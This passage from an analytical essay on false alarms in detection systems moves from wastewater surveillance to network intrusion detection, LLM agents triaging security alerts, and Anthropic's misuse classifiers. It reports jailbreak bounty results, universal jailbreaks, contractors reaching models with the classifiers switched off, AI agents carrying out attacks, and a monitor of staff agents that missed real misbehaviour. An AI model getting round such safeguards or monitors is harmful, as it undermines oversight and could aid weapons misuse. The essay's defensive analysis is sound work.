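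Aircraft waste may be a better place to look for viruses than city sewage. McLaren and colleagues at the CDC and the company Ginkgo Biosecurity compared pooled waste from planes at Boston's airport with sewage from the city's main treatment plant. Human viruses typically made up about 13 times as large a share of the aircraft samples, with increases ranging from 5.5-fold to 120-fold across ten groups of viruses. This is probably because aircraft waste doesn't pass through miles of bacteria-lined pipes. McLaren estimates that if one person in 1,000 had COVID-19, the sequencing needed to detect it would cost about $1,000 with city sewage and $75 with aircraft waste.

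The comparison covered only four days at one airport. An aircraft sample contains waste from far fewer people, so it may miss a rare infection. Sampling aircraft may also reduce false alarms less than it reduces costs, because eight of the 14 alerts in the Missouri trial involved ordinary gut viruses, and aircraft waste is richer in those too.

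## Detecting intrusions in computer networks

Network intrusion detectors have caught many real attacks, which BioWatch and the wastewater programmes have never had the chance to do. Organisations suffer break-ins often enough to count them, compare them with the alerts and correct their detectors. Even so, nearly all alerts come from something other than a successful attack.

### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

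A signature detector compares traffic and log entries with descriptions of known attacks and raises an alert when it finds a match. An anomaly detector learns what a user, program or network normally does and raises an alert when behaviour differs from that.

Signatures catch only attacks that somebody has already described, so they need constant updating. Anomaly detection is meant to catch new attacks, as well as intruders who log in with a stolen password and do nothing that matches a signature, but it produces more false alarms. A signature describes something that attackers do and other people mostly don't, whereas an anomaly detector flags anything unusual, and most unusual events on a network are harmless. For example, an employee might log in from a hotel at midnight, or a department might start copying its files to a new backup service. Disease surveillance has the same problem when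 an early flu season triggers an alarm.

Signatures can also cause false alarms. Making a signature more general, so that it catches more variants of an attack, usually makes it match more harmless activity too.

### Axelsson's calculation

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated how rare false alarms must be for a detector to be useful. He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, which produce a million log records a day, and one security officer who also has other duties. The site has two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, so the base rate is one in 50,000.

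| False-positive rate per event | False alarms per day | Precision at 100% sensitivity | Precision at 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

Axelsson wanted at least half the alarms to be real, which requires a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000. Studies of industrial plant operators suggested to him that people might stop trusting the alarms even then. The officer might have time to check 100 false alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that an officer who found at most two real intrusions alongside them would soon ignore every alarm.

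The anomaly detectors in the studies he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector in tests for DARPA came close to the target. However, those tests used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.

Axelsson admitted that his base rate was a guess. His target false alarm rate is proportional to it, so a site with one intrusion a month would need a rate about 60 times lower.

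### Why machine learning struggled outside the laboratory

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but hardly any organisation relied on one. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why, when the same methods were working well for product recommendations and spam filters.

Their main answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things like its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from huge numbers of both spam and ordinary messages, whereas an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal traffic, and its designers assume that whatever does not fit is an attack. That assumption would be reasonable if the training data covered everything normal, but traffic varies enormously, even within one organisation and from one hour to the next.

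Errors are also more serious than in other applications. A shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but an analyst may spend an hour on a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between what the detector reports and what the analyst needs to know. An analyst who learns that some traffic is unusual still does not know whether it is dangerous or whether the organisation permits it. Researchers could not easily discover these problems in the laboratory, because organisations rarely share their traffic and the standard public test data were simulated and about a decade old.

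They advised researchers to look for a narrow, well-understood kind of attack and to find out why a detector works before trusting its score. They did not conclude that machine learning was useless for security.

### What analysts mean by "false"

Large organisations send their alerts to a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts decide which to investigate. Published estimates of how many alerts are false vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated alert handling, cites industry reports of 40–45% and "empirical studies" of rates approaching 99%.

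*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven security operations centers. The 99% was one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. But one respondent estimated that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another estimated one in four.

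The analysts interviewed used "false positive" for two different things. Sometimes the detector is wrong. One company sells a piece of furniture that the analyst took to be a folding "drop table", and each sale sets off an alert because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. More often, analysts said, the detector correctly identifies what it was built to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will fire constantly at a company that knowingly runs old software. Alahmadi and colleagues call these cases benign triggers. They are false alarms but not analytic false positives, and a vendor could defend them much as the Department of Homeland Security defended BioWatch's.

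Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), measured the difference at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
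| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The alerts' precision was therefore about 0.01% for successful attacks, at least 27% for attacks of any kind, and at least 76% for whatever the rule was written to detect. Even the 0.01% figure is inflated, because only three attacks caused those 1,114 alerts, and one of them caused 1,101. Counting attacks instead of alerts gives one successful attack per 4.8 million alerts.

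Many benign triggers came from the centre's own defences, such as outside companies hired to test the network. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it. Software blocked or otherwise handled 45% of the alerts, which left 13,764 a day for a team of nine. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 229 hours a day.

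Teams that cannot read every alert often rewrite the detection rules to exclude known harmless causes. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exclusions accumulate and persist. Each one permanently removes some false alarms, but it may also remove a real alarm without anyone knowing.

Risk-based alerting, another remedy, scores each alert and notifies an analyst only when related alerts add up to a high risk. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) quotes one SOC whose "true positive rate", presumably the share of alerts that were real, rose from 7% to 33%. Such figures come from organisations that chose to adopt the method, and they don't measure how many attacks it missed.

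### Language models that investigate alerts

Language models can narrow Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap, because they can search logs, look up an address and explain what an alert probably means. Several groups have built agents that do an analyst's first round of triage, which is to either close an alert or pass it on for deeper investigation.

The best evidence from daily work comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers worked as analysts at a university's security operations center (SOC) and built an agent that gathers evidence and drafts a report. Six other analysts used it on 108 real tickets. The most frequent users saved 30–50% of their time, based on their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

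Analysts kept at least part of the agent's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen had the same cause, a kind of encrypted tunnel that looks suspicious on most networks but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew how common these tunnels were on campus, but none of the agent's tools could supply that base rate. Analysts judged seven alerts benign that the agent had called malicious, and the researchers considered only one of those seven a clear error by the agent.

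This study can't reveal how many attacks the agent missed. Analysts chose which tickets to give it, they saw its reasoning before deciding, and nobody checked the results independently. If the agent and the analyst both overlooked an attack, the record would show agreement.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured missed attacks using recorded alerts with known answers. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from a staged attack. GPT-4.1, in five standard agent designs, wrongly closed between 40% and 70% of those 225. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as though an empty search proved that nothing had happened. Asking the model to review its own verdict made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

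Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent gives a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than standard designs do. AIDA missed 3% of the attack alerts. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, but a small open-weight model did almost as well as GPT-4.1 within AIDA.

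However, the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither rule fired on any harmless activity in the sample. A filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have missed 2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is slightly better than AIDA.

Attacks were also far more common in the test than in a real alert stream. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which tested newer models, used one set of 100 alerts, half of them attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified all 50 attacks and wrongly flagged four of the 50 harmless alerts. The table shows what precision would be if 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks, as at the supercomputing centre. The counts of harmless alerts for the first two systems are calculated from their published scores.

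| System | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts passed on | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simplest design | 40% | about 1 of 1,022 | 99% | about 6% |
| AIDA | 3% | about 12 of 1,022 | 95% | about 0.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 4 of 50 | 93% | about 0.1% |

These figures are rough, because one or even a dozen errors are too few to measure a false-positive rate precisely. With 13,764 alerts a day, AIDA would pass on about 160 harmless ones and the simplest design about 13, so either would leave far fewer alerts to review. Whether that reduction justifies the missed attacks depends partly on how many alerts an attack sets off. An agent that closes 40% of attack alerts would still probably notice the break-in that caused 1,101 alerts, but it could miss another of the three attacks at the centre, which caused only one.

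Managers could easily overlook the real alerts that an agent misses. If 0.01% of alerts are real, an agent that misses 40% of the real ones is still correct on about 99.996% of the alerts it closes. An auditor would have to re-examine about 25,000 closed alerts to find one mistake.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres and have used language models. The interviewees' concern was shifting from false positives to attacks that staff miss because they rely too much on the model. Most valued the models for writing reports and summarising intelligence, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

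### Frequent small attacks and rare catastrophic ones

The supercomputing centre recorded 227 successful attacks in 20 years, so its analysts had real attacks to learn from, unlike BioWatch's officials. After an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without setting off a network alert, the team wrote a new rule, which later caught somebody mining Bitcoin from an internal account. Analysts can also check most alerts against stored logs.

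Known attacks also allow a direct but rough estimate of sensitivity. Network alerts revealed seven of the 11 known successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 30% to 90%, and it may be even lower because the count omits undiscovered attacks.

But this feedback comes from common attacks. A centre that improves its rules after many cases of password guessing and cryptocurrency mining learns little from them about an attack meant to shut down a power grid. Detection fell on unfamiliar attacks in the DARPA tests, an early sign of this problem.

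The number of alerts does not indicate how serious an attack is. In one case with 1,101 alerts, the intruder got in through a database account that had no password, which set off no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the hijacked machine began scanning hundreds of others. Yang and colleagues note that an intruder who had stayed quiet might have been hard to detect. Intruders who stole only passwords or meeting notes caused no useful network alerts. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) adds that tools which rank alerts by how unusual they are often do badly against attackers who use a system's own legitimate commands, a method it associates with advanced, long-running intrusions.

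A detector's record against common attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect catastrophic ones. Network defenders have recorded many incidents, but few if any were catastrophic, so they are closer to BioWatch's position of having almost no real cases to test a detector against.

### Would more attacks make alarms more believable?

AI agents can now carry out attacks, although AI companies try to block this with classifiers. If agents make attacks more common, the base rate should rise, and precision with it. Precision would improve substantially well before attacks reached the "say 30% or more" that Axelsson suggested would be needed. He doubted that attacks would ever grow fast enough to matter. If his imaginary site had a detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, its precision would be 2% with two intrusions a day, 17% with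 20, and 50% with 100, which would still be only 0.1% of events.

This assumes that harmless activity stays the same, and it probably won't. Employees use AI agents too, and an agent that logs in at 3 a.m. and opens hundreds of files may look much like an intruder. Defenders also react to attacks in ways that set off alerts. After the discovery of a serious flaw in the widely used software Log4j in late 2021, both attackers and the companies that the supercomputing centre had hired to test its security scanned its network for the flaw. The companies' scans caused about 2.5 million harmless alerts.

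The effect also depends on whether the additional attacks succeed. If failed attempts at the centre rose tenfold and everything else stayed the same, the share of alerts that came from any attack would rise from 27% to 79%. The share that came from successful attacks would fall by about 70%, because the same 1,114 alerts would be among 50 million. An analyst who treated an alert as a sign of an attack would be right more often, but would have a harder time finding an attack that succeeded.

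Catastrophic attacks might also become more common if AI gives more people the skill to carry them out. But a rise in ordinary attacks alone would not make an alarm more likely to signal a catastrophic attack, and it would leave analysts less time to look for one.

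## Classifiers that detect dangerous use of AI models

An AI company controls the systems through which requests reach its model, so it can check a request for help with a weapon before the model answers. A classifier can also stop an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas a BioWatch alarm comes at least 12 hours after a sampler catches a microbe. But this speed does not make it easier to distinguish a threat from the many harmless questions that students, doctors and novelists ask about dangerous microbes.

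### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its detectors constitutional classifiers, after the "constitution" of written rules behind them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds and uses one:

1. Staff write rules in ordinary language. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas.
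2. A Claude model uses the rules to write a large number of example requests and answers, some harmless and some harmful. The developers have some of these translated into other languages, and others rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards.
3. Engineers train the classifier on these examples. They add a set of harmless requests from a contractor, to teach it what not to flag.
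4. In use, the classifier scores what the user asks and what the model answers. A score above the threshold raises a flag.
5. The company acts on the flag. It can refuse the request, fall back to a less capable model, or review the user's account.

In the second step, Anthropic invents examples of attacks. This addresses a problem that Sommer and Paxson found in network security, where detectors had too few examples of attacks to learn from. However, a real attacker's requests may not resemble the invented ones.

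TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company's safeguards plan includes slower, more powerful classifiers that search for jailbreak attempts offline, and that the company removes users who keep trying. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company offers no service, so readers cannot tell from it how many people had asked about weapons.

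### Estimating the false-positive rate from ordinary traffic

A company cannot calculate a false-positive rate directly, because nobody has sorted its millions of conversations into harmless and malicious ones. It can easily count flags, however. If p is the base rate, then:

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

If one exchange in a million is malicious, correct flags can make up at most 0.0001% of traffic. A classifier that flags 0.05% of all traffic must then have a false-positive rate between 0.0499% and 0.05%, whatever its sensitivity. The flag rate would be a poor estimate of the false-positive rate only if malicious exchanges were far more common. At one in 5,000, up to 40% of the flags could be correct.

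Anthropic published its first such figure in February 2025. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

The next system, which Anthropic described in January 2026, did much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05%, measured by shadow deployment, which means running the classifier on live traffic without acting on its flags. Users never saw a refusal, so they had no reason to reword their questions and distort the count. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that the measurement covered a month of traffic to one model. It calls the result a refusal rate "on harmless queries", though strictly it is the flag rate on all queries.

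Applied to 10 million exchanges, one of them malicious, the two published rates give:

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Flags | 38,000 | 5,000 |
| Real threats among them | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Precision | at most 0.003% | at most 0.02% |

The newer system refuses 33,000 fewer harmless users, which is a large practical gain, but its flags are still wrong at least 4,999 times in 5,000. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall by another factor of 5,000, to one in 10 million. A precision of 0.02% may be tolerable when the only consequence is that one harmless exchange in 2,000 goes unanswered, but it would not be if each flag led to a ban.

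The unit in the 2025 sample was a conversation, while the newer classifier scores each exchange, meaning one request and its answer. If the 0.05% applies to each exchange and errors are independent, a conversation of 20 exchanges has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag.

Anthropic could not measure sensitivity from the flag rate, so it relied on synthetic attacks and red-teaming. In 2025 it tested a Claude model with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which means they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Dividing 95% by the 0.38% false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio of 250. If one exchange in 10 million is malicious, a flag raises the chance of malice to about one in 40,000.

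That assumes real attackers do no better than the synthetic prompts, but some people did better. Anthropic opened the system to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past at least one question, four got past all eight, and one of these used what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across the questions. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

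### Two stages

The 2025 system examined requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced this with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer that looks innocent by itself may be harmful in context. This change alone would have increased the computing power the safeguards needed by 50%, so they split the work between two classifiers. A small one screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which decides whether to block them.

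A false alarm in the first stage uses a little computing time, and the user never notices it. The researchers could therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming data. In an earlier version of the design, about 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier in the second stage. At that rate, the larger classifier would process about a million of every 10 million exchanges and would have to clear 99.5% of them to reach a final flag rate of 0.05%.

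The final version has an even cheaper first stage, called a linear probe. As a language model reads and writes, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe turns these into a probability of harm:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In training, the researchers average the probe's scores over a run of neighbouring tokens, because otherwise a single odd word could cause a whole conversation to be flagged. The complete system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

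A second stage can also throw away real alarms. Anthropic uses a similar two-stage system to detect misbehaviour by the AI agents its own staff use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but also removed most of the true positives in two of the tests.

Cunningham and colleagues tested successive versions of the misuse classifiers by paying red-teamers to attack them with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

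| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version, with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the vulnerability counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours. Paid participants had not found one for the two-stage version without probes either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

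These rates also don't measure the share of real attacks that would succeed, because most attempts are made by people still looking for a method that works, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. The rates also depend on the testers' skills. OpenAI points out that most expert red-teamers cannot judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience of defeating a model's safeguards, so it pairs the two groups for its most sophisticated tests.

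### The launch and revision of Claude Fable 5

In 2025 Anthropic aimed its blocks at a small range of biological weapons, which keeps the flag rate low. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse and was not trying to block everything that might kill people.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier detected a request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the system switched to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

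Five per cent is a hundred times 0.05%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many exchanges and the later figure covers several subjects. The later figure is also an average over all users, and the rate for a particular user can be very different. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them fell back, biology would add only two percentage points to the total. A biologist would still find the new model useless for work, while someone building a web shop might never see a fallback.

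Anthropic gave several reasons for making the classifier so broad. Its tests suggested that the model could outperform experts at some complex biological tasks, so the company worried about well-resourced groups using it for dangerous research, as well as novices trying to make known weapons. Building a narrower classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Falling back to another model was also less disruptive than refusing, because the user still got an answer from a capable model.

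Anthropic expected legitimate biologists to be frustrated, but the protest that made headlines came from AI researchers and developers and concerned a different safeguard. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that they accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it backed down. Biology users could at least see each fallback, which makes false alarms easier to correct because people can complain only about the ones they know of.

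On 7 August Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was the newer Claude Opus 5.

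The 85% figure also gives a rough idea of how well the first version worked. If the new classifier still catches everything it is supposed to, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary even by Anthropic's own rules. The first version's precision was then at most about 15%, counting every request Anthropic wanted to block as a true alarm. Its precision for actual attempts to build a weapon must have been far lower.

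Anthropic's rules cover "dual-use" requests, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Its example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If a chemist doing similar work today triggers a fallback, Anthropic counts the classifier as correct even though there is no threat. The Department of Homeland Security counted BioWatch's alarms in much the same way. But Anthropic admits that it is blocking legitimate research.

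Anthropic did not publish a miss rate with the revision, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content. Fallbacks can drop by 85% because a classifier has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it lets more of both through. Anthropic says its classifier got better, and the retraining makes this plausible, but outsiders can't check without knowing the sensitivity before and after the change. Red-teaming is a partial substitute. At launch, a bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

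Some researchers do publish both numbers. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) describes an experimental safeguard for scientific AI systems that, in one of its settings, had a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 6.7%. These are poor figures for screening the public. In 10 million exchanges that included one malicious request, the safeguard would raise about 670,000 false alarms and have a 40% chance of missing the malicious request. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same calculation for Fable 5.

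The next release brought a similar cut in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in its programming tool, Claude Code. Part of this reduction came from Anthropic now allowing users to ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. BioWatch likewise eliminated a source of false alarms when it stopped testing for *Brucella*. Removing a category reduces alarms without making the detector more accurate, and whether it is wise depends on how dangerous the category is.

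### When an investigation cannot settle the alarm

BioWatch officials could recognize a false alarm by waiting a week and seeing that nobody had fallen ill. Investigators of AI misuse often can't do this, because the threat they are looking for is an intention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biological cases that the company thought serious enough to publish, but does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm.

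The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Similar research could lead to better vaccines. Anthropic investigated further partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

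In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to the weakest models, which Anthropic believes gave only limited help. The classifiers largely did not block the other three cases, which were a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox and two projects on venoms and toxins with stated medical aims. The classifier let the toxin work through by design, because it was built to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

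These cases do not fit neatly into the "threat present" and "no threat present" columns, and even the person typing may not know which applies. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Although investigators had picked out this group as suspicious, most of the efforts appeared to be ordinary civilian science.

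### Verified access

Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier can't both allow the benefits of advanced biology and prevent the harm, because it can't reliably detect intent. The company therefore checks the user as well as the request. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser biology safeguards. A parallel programme serves people who defend computer networks. When Anthropic released the two models, it had enrolled its first life scientists in partnership with the US government, and only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

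Identity verification changes the base rate of malicious users both among people who pass the check and among those who don't. In an invented example, 10,000 people want help with advanced virology, and ten of them are malicious. Nine thousand pass the check, including one of the ten. The same classifier screens both groups, catching every malicious user and wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

| | Everyone together | Verified | Not verified |
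|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious users | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Base rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 111 |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 450 | about 50 |
| Precision | 2% | 0.2% | 15% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three columns, but a flag on an unverified user is about 70 times as likely to be correct as one on a verified user. A company can therefore eliminate most of the false alarms by relaxing the safeguards for the verified group, where nearly every flag interrupts honest work, while keeping them strict for everyone else.

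But the identity check is itself a detector, and it can miss malicious users. In the example, one malicious user passes it and now faces weaker safeguards than before. About 990 honest people remain outside the programme, perhaps because they are students or work in a country it does not cover, and they attract more suspicion than they did when the professionals were in the same group. The benefit depends on how well the check separates malicious users from honest ones, which may be hard to measure when so few malicious users are known.

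### Traffic that no classifier examined

A classifier's sensitivity and flag rate describe only the traffic it examines. If it examines 80% of malicious requests and catches 95% of those, the company catches 76% of all malicious requests. Anthropic discovered a coverage gap like this in its own system and disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026.

Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes the risk report's account of this traffic. The biological classifiers did not run on any of it from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and many of the vendors that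 hired them lacked adequate screening.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use that switched off both blocking and logging. Reviewers received no records, so they had no sign that anything was wrong. If the classifiers had been running with a flag rate of 0.05%, they would have raised about 66,000 flags on those exchanges. A working detector regularly produces some false alarms, so zero flags from that much traffic should prompt someone to check whether the detector is on.

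Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teamers whose job was to ask dangerous questions. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The review is reassuring, but staff would not have seen any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

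A second lapse affected the same platforms. A few contractors gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block harmful biological requests. No detector flagged the access. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the breach within 90 minutes.

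Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, in February 2026. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main worry. He writes that if somebody claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

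## Confirming an alarm with further tests

A second test can make an alarm about a rare threat much more believable, because it starts from better odds than the first test did. When a threat is present in one case in a million, an alarm from the example detector, with its 99% sensitivity and 0.1% false-positive rate, leaves odds of about 1 to 1,000. Suppose the second test has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, so its likelihood ratio is 95. If it also comes back positive, Bayes' rule gives:

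(1 / 1,000) × 95 = 95 / 1,000

That is a probability of about 9%. A positive result from a third test of the same quality would raise it to about 90%.

The second test in this example is ten times as likely as the first to flag a harmless case. But it examines only about 1,000 of every million cases that the first test examines, so the operator can afford to spend hundreds of times as much on each one.

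A negative result on the second test divides the odds of a threat by about 20, because the test misses 5% of real threats and clears 99% of harmless cases. The chance of a threat falls to about one in 20,000, which is still 50 times the original base rate.

### When both tests make the same mistake

This calculation holds only if the two tests make independent errors. Suppose instead that 30% of the first test's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second test. Of 1,000 false alarms, the second test confirms all 300 with that cause and 1% of the other 700, or 307 in total. It has a 95% chance of confirming the one real threat, so the probability of a threat after two positive results is only about 0.3%, instead of 9%.

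If c is the share of false alarms with a shared cause, the second test's likelihood ratio is:

sensitivity / [c + (1 − c) × false-positive rate]

| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | False alarms confirmed, per 1,000 | Probability of a threat after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 20 | 5% |
| 5% | 60 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 109 | 0.9% |
| 30% | 307 | 0.3% |

Even a 1% overlap nearly halves the value of the second test. Making that test more accurate in other respects hardly helps, because its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/c, where c is the overlap. For a 30% overlap, that limit is 3.3. A third test with the same weakness would make matters slightly worse, since it would remove only seven more false alarms and might miss the real threat. A third test of the same quality but unaffected by the shared cause would raise the probability that the threat is real to about 23%.

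To estimate how often both tests give a false alarm on the same case, the operator has to run the second test on a sample of the first test's false alarms. Laboratory figures for each test on its own don't measure this overlap.

A confirming test should use different evidence from the test that raised the alarm. Repeating a DNA test on the same air filter can catch a laboratory error, but it can't rule out a false alarm caused by a harmless relative of the target bacterium, as happened with BioWatch. Hospital records are better evidence because harmless bacteria don't send people to hospital, although patients may take days to appear after a real attack.

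Language models that check one another have a similar weakness, because two copies of a model that read the same log are likely to misread it in the same way. Models from different companies may also share mistakes, since they learned from much of the same text. The AIDA system of Tsegai and colleagues hides the first model's reasoning from the second, which removes one reason for the two to agree, but both still depend on the same logs. Anthropic's two-stage misuse classifiers also work from a single exchange, so the second stage rereads the same evidence more carefully. An analyst who phones the employee whose account set off an alert gets evidence that the models did not have.

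Every stage misses some real threats, because a threat must test positive at all of them to be confirmed. Two tests with sensitivities of 99% and 95% together catch 94% of threats if their misses are independent, and adding a third test with 95% sensitivity would reduce that to 89%. The loss is smaller if the tests tend to miss the same faint threats. Each stage also adds delay, which was a serious problem for BioWatch officials waiting for more samples.

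### Missile warning

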